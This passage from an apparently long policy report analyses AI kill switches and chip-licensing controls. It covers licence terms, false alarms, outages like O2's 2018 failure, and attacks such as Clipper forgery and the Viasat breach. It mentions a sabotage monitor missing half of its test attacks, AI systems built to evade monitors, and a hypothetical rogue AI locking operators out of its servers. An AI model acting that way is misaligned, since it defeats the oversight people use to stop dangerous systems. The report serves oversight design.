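### The US chip security bills

At the start of December 2026, Congress was close to requiring controls on the location of exported AI chips, but not a licence to run them. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had put three bills into its version of the annual defence act. The Trump administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them. Eastland reports that congressional leaders and the last committee chairman whose consent they needed have since agreed to include all three in the final act, with few changes. None was law by 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

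Besides the Match Act, the package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad.

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, comes closest to a switch. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories of them. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Periodic visits by auditors would have satisfied it, so the chips might not have needed new technology. Rehman objects that these visits should be unannounced, since owners could otherwise move the evidence.

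The March text also allowed the department to require stronger mechanisms later, though possibly not until about four years after the law passed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says the bill would have officials assess whether chips need such mechanisms, including ones that check a chip's workload, slow it down or act as a kill switch. Congress had not published the final text by early December, so it was unclear whether the assessment requirement was still in it.

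Some of the bill's requirements have already become weaker. The March version required a rule making companies report chips that failed a location check. A June amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), let the department decide whether to require such reports.

Nvidia is acting before the law requires it to. Eastland reports that the company will require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. This makes a private company responsible for part of the register. Foreign buyers may reasonably ask what else the software could do after a future update.

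### Shared vetoes under a treaty

A treaty could give importing countries a say in how other governments use the switch. Under Belfield's plan, each government would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would check that national rules met a common standard. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. The plan would give importers clear rules, but exporting countries would still control the supply.

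Petrie and colleagues suggest that multiple states approve training runs, which would let importers share the control itself. The choice of states and voting rule would matter more than the cryptography. If the United States, China, the European Union, India and Japan each held a key, and any three keys could approve a run, the United States, the EU and Japan could approve their own runs and block all of China's. China would then have little reason to join.

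If the United States and China each had a veto, either could block the other's training runs indefinitely. That might suit two governments that both want to slow down but don't trust each other to do it. It would be dangerous if the veto also covered renewals for services already running, because one government could refuse renewals during a trade dispute and shut down AI services that the other's hospitals rely on. Both would more easily accept joint approval if it covered only new large training runs and each state continued to license its own existing services.

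A state that fears being cut off might prefer a model that nobody can withdraw. Petrie and colleagues describe how a leading developer could place its model on secure chips in another country. That country would get permanent, private use of the model but could not copy it, alter it or remove its safeguards. This would protect an ally from a repeat of June 2026, but the developer could not withdraw the model if it later proved dangerous.

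Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least developed. An early agreement would therefore have to depend on legal promises and inspections, and a state that lost a vote on a training run could still start it and accept the consequences.

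## Failures, false alarms and attacks on the switch

The system that carries out activation decisions can go wrong no matter who makes them. A lapse occurs when permission fails to arrive although nobody meant to refuse it. A false alarm stops a system that was working properly, and a missed alarm leaves a dangerous one running. An attacker can take control of the switch, either to run what the authoriser has forbidden or to stop what it has approved.

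### How long a licence should last

Suppose each renewal replaces the owner's licence with a new one lasting T days, and the owner renews halfway through each licence. If the authoriser goes offline just before a renewal is due, the owner has T/2 days left. If the authoriser decides to stop the owner just after a renewal, the system can run for T more days. The last column of the table applies this to the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier.

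| Licence term | Outage it is sure to survive | Longest run after a refusal | Operations possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 |

A defiant owner with a 30-day licence could complete a whole training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after the authoriser had decided to stop it, compared with about 3.5% of the run on a one-day licence.

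Renewing more often improves this trade-off, as with the daily top-ups described earlier. Hourly renewal of a one-day licence would cover a 23-hour outage. But a system can never survive an outage longer than the time it can run after a refusal, because no licence arrives in either case and the chip cannot distinguish the two. Hourly renewal also means 8,760 approvals a year for each cluster, too many for people to examine them all, so software would have to approve most of them.

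A grace period lets a chip keep running after its licence expires. If the chip runs at full speed, a seven-day licence with three days' grace is a ten-day licence. A grace period is more useful if the chip slows down during it. At a tenth of normal speed, 30 days' grace allows only three days' work at full speed, which could keep a small service going but would be of little use for training.

The authoriser could also appoint a backup office with its own key, which could sign only short extensions. The backup would need an up-to-date list of refusals, or a refused owner could apply there instead.

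A lapse becomes permanent if the authoriser loses its signing keys. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, with strict physical security at each because any copy could be stolen.

### The certificate that stopped O2

At 4:30 am on 6 December 2018, a security certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to mobile networks. A certificate is a digital credential that other software checks before trusting a program or device, and it normally has an end date. When this one expired, the software that managed phones' connections failed. The British operator O2 lost data services for all 25 million direct customers, and some calls and texts also failed, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a report by the communications regulator Ofcom.

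The outage also affected seven million customers of Sky Mobile, Tesco Mobile and giffgaff, which use O2's network, according to TechRadar's *O2 to seek compensation from Ericsson over UK outage*. Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) reports that it affected London's transport timetable service and some National Health Service trusts as well. In Japan, SoftBank lost its 4G service nationwide for almost four and a half hours. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) reports that the software had been in operation for nine months, and that carriers in 11 countries had outages at the same time.

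O2's incident managers were at work within 20 minutes, but they and Ericsson needed about 12 hours to find a fix. They then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, and the outage lasted almost 23 hours. O2 had tested the software before accepting it. But Ericsson had written the certificate into the code without pointing it out as a risk, and O2's tests were not designed to find such a fault. Ofcom concluded that O2 had not broken its legal duties.

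If an AI authoriser failed for 23 hours, a cluster on a one-day licence could stop after 12 hours, while one on a 30-day licence would be unaffected. Unlike O2, the authoriser would know when its licences expired, but its servers and the chips' firmware might contain forgotten certificates. Engineers could look for these by running a test system with its clock set a year or more ahead.

Everyone with the faulty software lost service together because every copy had the same expiry date. An authoriser can avoid this by staggering renewals. If owners renew their 30-day licences every 15 days, with renewals spread evenly across those days, officials have 15 days to repair an outage before any cluster stops. About a fifteenth of the clusters then stop on each day after that.

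SoftBank recovered by reverting to an older software version. The rollback protection in the firmware lock described earlier would prevent this, so the manufacturer would first have to sign and distribute a repaired version. That could prolong the outage.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose the chance of an emergency on any day is 0.1%, and a monitor detects 95% of emergencies but raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Over 100,000 days there would be about 100 emergencies, and the monitor would catch about 95 of them. It would also raise about 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 days. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, would be real.

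There are about 10.5 false alarms for every real one, so shutting a system down automatically when an alarm sounds is worthwhile if stopping a real emergency prevents more than 10.5 times the harm that a needless shutdown causes. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, pausing training on 10,000 chips for a day costs $480,000, so automatic shutdown would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about $5 million of harm in each real emergency. It is much harder to justify for a model that helps to run a hospital, where a needless shutdown might injure patients.

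A second check would remove most of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates but relied on different evidence, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so 90% of confirmed alarms would be real. It would also delay the response and miss about five more emergencies. If both checks relied on the same faulty log, the second would add very little.

A graded response can use both checks. The first alarm could automatically slow the system or cut off its tools, and a confirmed alarm could shut it down. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says the bill's sponsors want this kind of response. The early steps need to be easy to reverse because most of them will be unnecessary. Otherwise, staff may start ignoring the alarms after several false ones in a row.

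Nobody knows the real error rates for AI emergencies, and people may disagree about whether an alarm was false even after the event. According to the Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026), Anthropic called the June 2026 order against its models a misunderstanding, while White House officials considered the threat serious.

The 95% detection rate is probably too high for a system that is trying to hide. Anthropic's sabotage monitor missed 20 of the 40 attacks in its test, and Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A more sensitive monitor would catch more emergencies but would usually raise more false alarms.

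Expiring licences do not protect against a missed alarm, because an authoriser that sees nothing wrong will keep renewing them. Even when an attack is known, the authoriser may not know which licence to withdraw. *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in was public for five days before OpenAI identified its models as the source. Until then, an authoriser relying on public information would not have known whose permission to withdraw. Random inspections would help because they do not depend on an alarm.

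### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a kill switch would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia says that good security uses several layers so that no single flaw can disable a system, and that a built-in switch creates such a flaw. It also objects that the owner could not remove the switch, and compares the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone because they are optional and the user controls them.

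Nvidia points out that its chips are in CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar. A careless mandate could damage these systems, but the main licensing proposals cover high-performance data centre chips and would not affect most of these devices.

Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed and the government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and other communications but gave the government a way to listen. Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains that two chips had to exchange a "Law Enforcement Access Field" before they could communicate. The field contained a copy of the conversation's key, encrypted with a second key that the government held. Police wiretapping a call could use the second key to recover the first and decrypt the conversation.

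In 1994 Blaze, a computer scientist, found a way to forge the field. The receiving chip checked it with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. Citizendium's *Clipper chip* notes that a forged field was useless to eavesdroppers, so users who forged one kept the strong encryption and escaped the surveillance.

The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let the chip's own user defeat the control, but it did not let a stranger listen to anyone's calls. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will get around AI chip locks than that hackers will take them over. Critics of kill switches, however, usually cite Clipper as a back door that outsiders could exploit. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, a 2026 opinion article in CyberScoop, describes the flaw this way.

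### A switch that attackers did capture

The February 2022 attack on the satellite internet company Viasat is a closer precedent for capture. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* describes how an intruder got in through a misconfigured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and sent the modems legitimate management commands. Tens of thousands of modems went offline, including most of those active in Ukraine.

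The commands had overwritten data in the modems' memory. A factory update could restore the modems, but Viasat and its supplier shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because that was faster, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*. The wind turbine company Enercon also lost remote control of a fifth of its turbines in Germany, according to research cited by Aerospace America.

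The attack on Viasat supports Nvidia's warning about central control, but the intruder used the company's ordinary maintenance system, and the modems had no government kill switch. Cloud companies and AI developers already run systems that can stop thousands of machines, so rejecting a new switch would not remove these dangers.

### What the designers can answer

Signed licences would have blocked the method used against Viasat, because an intruder on the management network would not have had the signing key. Chips with expiring licences also have no "off" message to forge. To stop an approved cluster, an attacker would have to keep licences from reaching it until its allowance ran out, which would take at least 15 days on the 30-day licence above. A switch that acts instantly is faster in an emergency, but it gives defenders no such warning if somebody steals its key.

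A thief with the signing key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. These precautions matter more in his design than in most, because the factory fixes the matching public key in the circuit. If thieves obtained enough keys to sign for one batch, those chips would accept forged licences for as long as they worked.

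The designers also reply that the lock's design can be public and that checking a signature does not require access to the owner's data. These are good answers to the charge of a hidden back door. However, Petrie's blocks are so far only designs, and he lists preventing data leaks and wrongful blocking only as goals for them.

Rohlf (2024) argues that if every chip has the same software flaw, one discovery could unlock them all cheaply, and that the flaw is hard to fix when an adversary holds the chips. Requiring chips to run only with current firmware does not help once the owner has bypassed the part that enforces the requirement. Rohlf wants each chip to need its own costly attack. The thousands of blocks in Petrie's design are meant to achieve this, but a firmware lock probably cannot.

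Nvidia's objection about control also still applies, because a lock can restrain a defiant owner only if the owner cannot remove it. Publishing the design does not resolve the objection, because a foreign buyer who fully trusts the circuit may still distrust the government that signs the licences.

### Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act

Critics make similar arguments against the AI Kill Switch Act. CyberScoop's article argues that the bill, like Clipper, builds a point of failure into technology that people depend on. It concedes that the comparison has limits, since Clipper threatened the secrecy of messages and the bill threatens the availability of AI systems. It also asks why a foreign government would run American agents that Washington could order offline.

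*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by self-described lawyers and technologists, imagines a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers. It argues that a kill switch would not solve such a problem and would create new risks for infrastructure, and it favours requiring rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer predicts that officials are far more likely to misuse the power than to stop an attack with it. He recalls a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

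The security objection is weaker against this bill than against a chip lock. A company that hosts a model can already turn it off, and the bill would not connect the government to its servers. The bill could still make existing controls more attractive to attackers by requiring companies to keep them ready for use. An attacker could also shut a model down without breaking in, by using a forged emergency order to trick an employee. Companies would therefore need a quick and reliable way to confirm that an order is genuine.

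Thierer's worry about misuse is harder to address with engineering, because a signature proves who gave an order but not whether the order was justified.

### Getting by without the model

If a model stopped working, a hospital that uses it to summarise records would lose staff time, and one that uses it to spot deteriorating patients could miss a warning. A utility might have to forecast demand by older methods. Companies have built processes around particular models, and Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that those processes could break down overnight. Smaller firms face more risk, according to the article, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

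During the June 2026 suspension, the backup worked better for people than for automated software. People who opened a new session in Anthropic's own products got their default model or Claude Opus 4.8. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and other companies' software that called Fable 5 stopped getting answers. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that the error message directed users to Opus 4.8. A person can act on that message, but an automated process fails unless somebody has programmed it to switch models.

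The backup also must not depend on whatever has failed. An O2 customer who kept a giffgaff phone for emergencies would have lost data on both in 2018, because giffgaff uses O2's network. An older Claude model is a good backup if the government suspends a newer one, but not if it suspends Anthropic. A rival's model is no help if both companies rent chips whose licences have lapsed. For essential work, a hospital could keep a small open-weight model on its own machines, or have a procedure that needs no AI.

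Backups need spare capacity too. When SoftBank's 4G network failed, the extra traffic caused problems on its 3G network. If millions of users moved to an older model at once, its provider might have to serve hospitals first.

An authoriser that plans not to renew a licence for ordinary reasons could announce this a month ahead, so that customers have time to switch to another system. In an emergency, a month's notice would give a defiant operator time to copy the weights or hide the system. The authoriser could instead stop the dangerous functions at once and let essential customers use a restricted version for a few days. An earlier version may suit them better, provided it does not have the same fault.

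Companies should first list which of their processes use AI and which provider each relies on, as Darren Guccione of Keeper Security advises in ITPro's article. They could then turn the model off for an afternoon without warning staff, and record what fails and how long the switch to the backup takes. Such drills may be rare. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, but if the figure is even roughly right, many organisations are unprepared to stop an agent themselves. Bhargava reports that some are already asking vendors for that ability in their contracts.

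### Which systems should stop by default

The choice between fail-closed and fail-open depends on what a needless stop would cost. The licence terms below are illustrative.

| Use | If permission lapses | Licence term | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Save progress and stop | 1 day | Expensive chips sit idle |
| Public chat service | Move to an older approved model without tools, then stop after a grace period | 7 days | Service gets worse, and the older model may also be unsafe |
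| Critical infrastructure | Keep a small, fixed service running and alert staff | 90 days | A refused system may run for three months |

Training should normally be fail-closed, because no patient or customer depends on an unfinished model. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a stop means idle time and perhaps a few hours of lost work.

A public chat service should switch to the restricted mode before it shuts down completely. Most users could do without the newest model for a week, and removing tools would prevent the service from acting on other systems. The provider would have to prepare this mode and get it approved in advance, because it could not request approval while the authoriser was offline.

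The case for fail-open is strongest for critical infrastructure, but a chip that always kept running without permission would not be effectively locked. A long licence for a small number of chips is safer. Eight chips at the speed assumed earlier would perform about 2.5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days, or 0.25% of the EU threshold, so a hospital with eight chips could not secretly train a frontier model in that time. About 400 such hospitals could together reach the threshold in the same period, which is a reason to limit how fast their chips can exchange data with other sites.

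Eight chips can still run a dangerous model that somebody has already trained. Staff at a hospital or power station therefore need their own shutdown switch that works without the authoriser, and manual controls they can use when the model is off. An operator that has practised running for a week without AI could accept a licence much shorter than 90 days.
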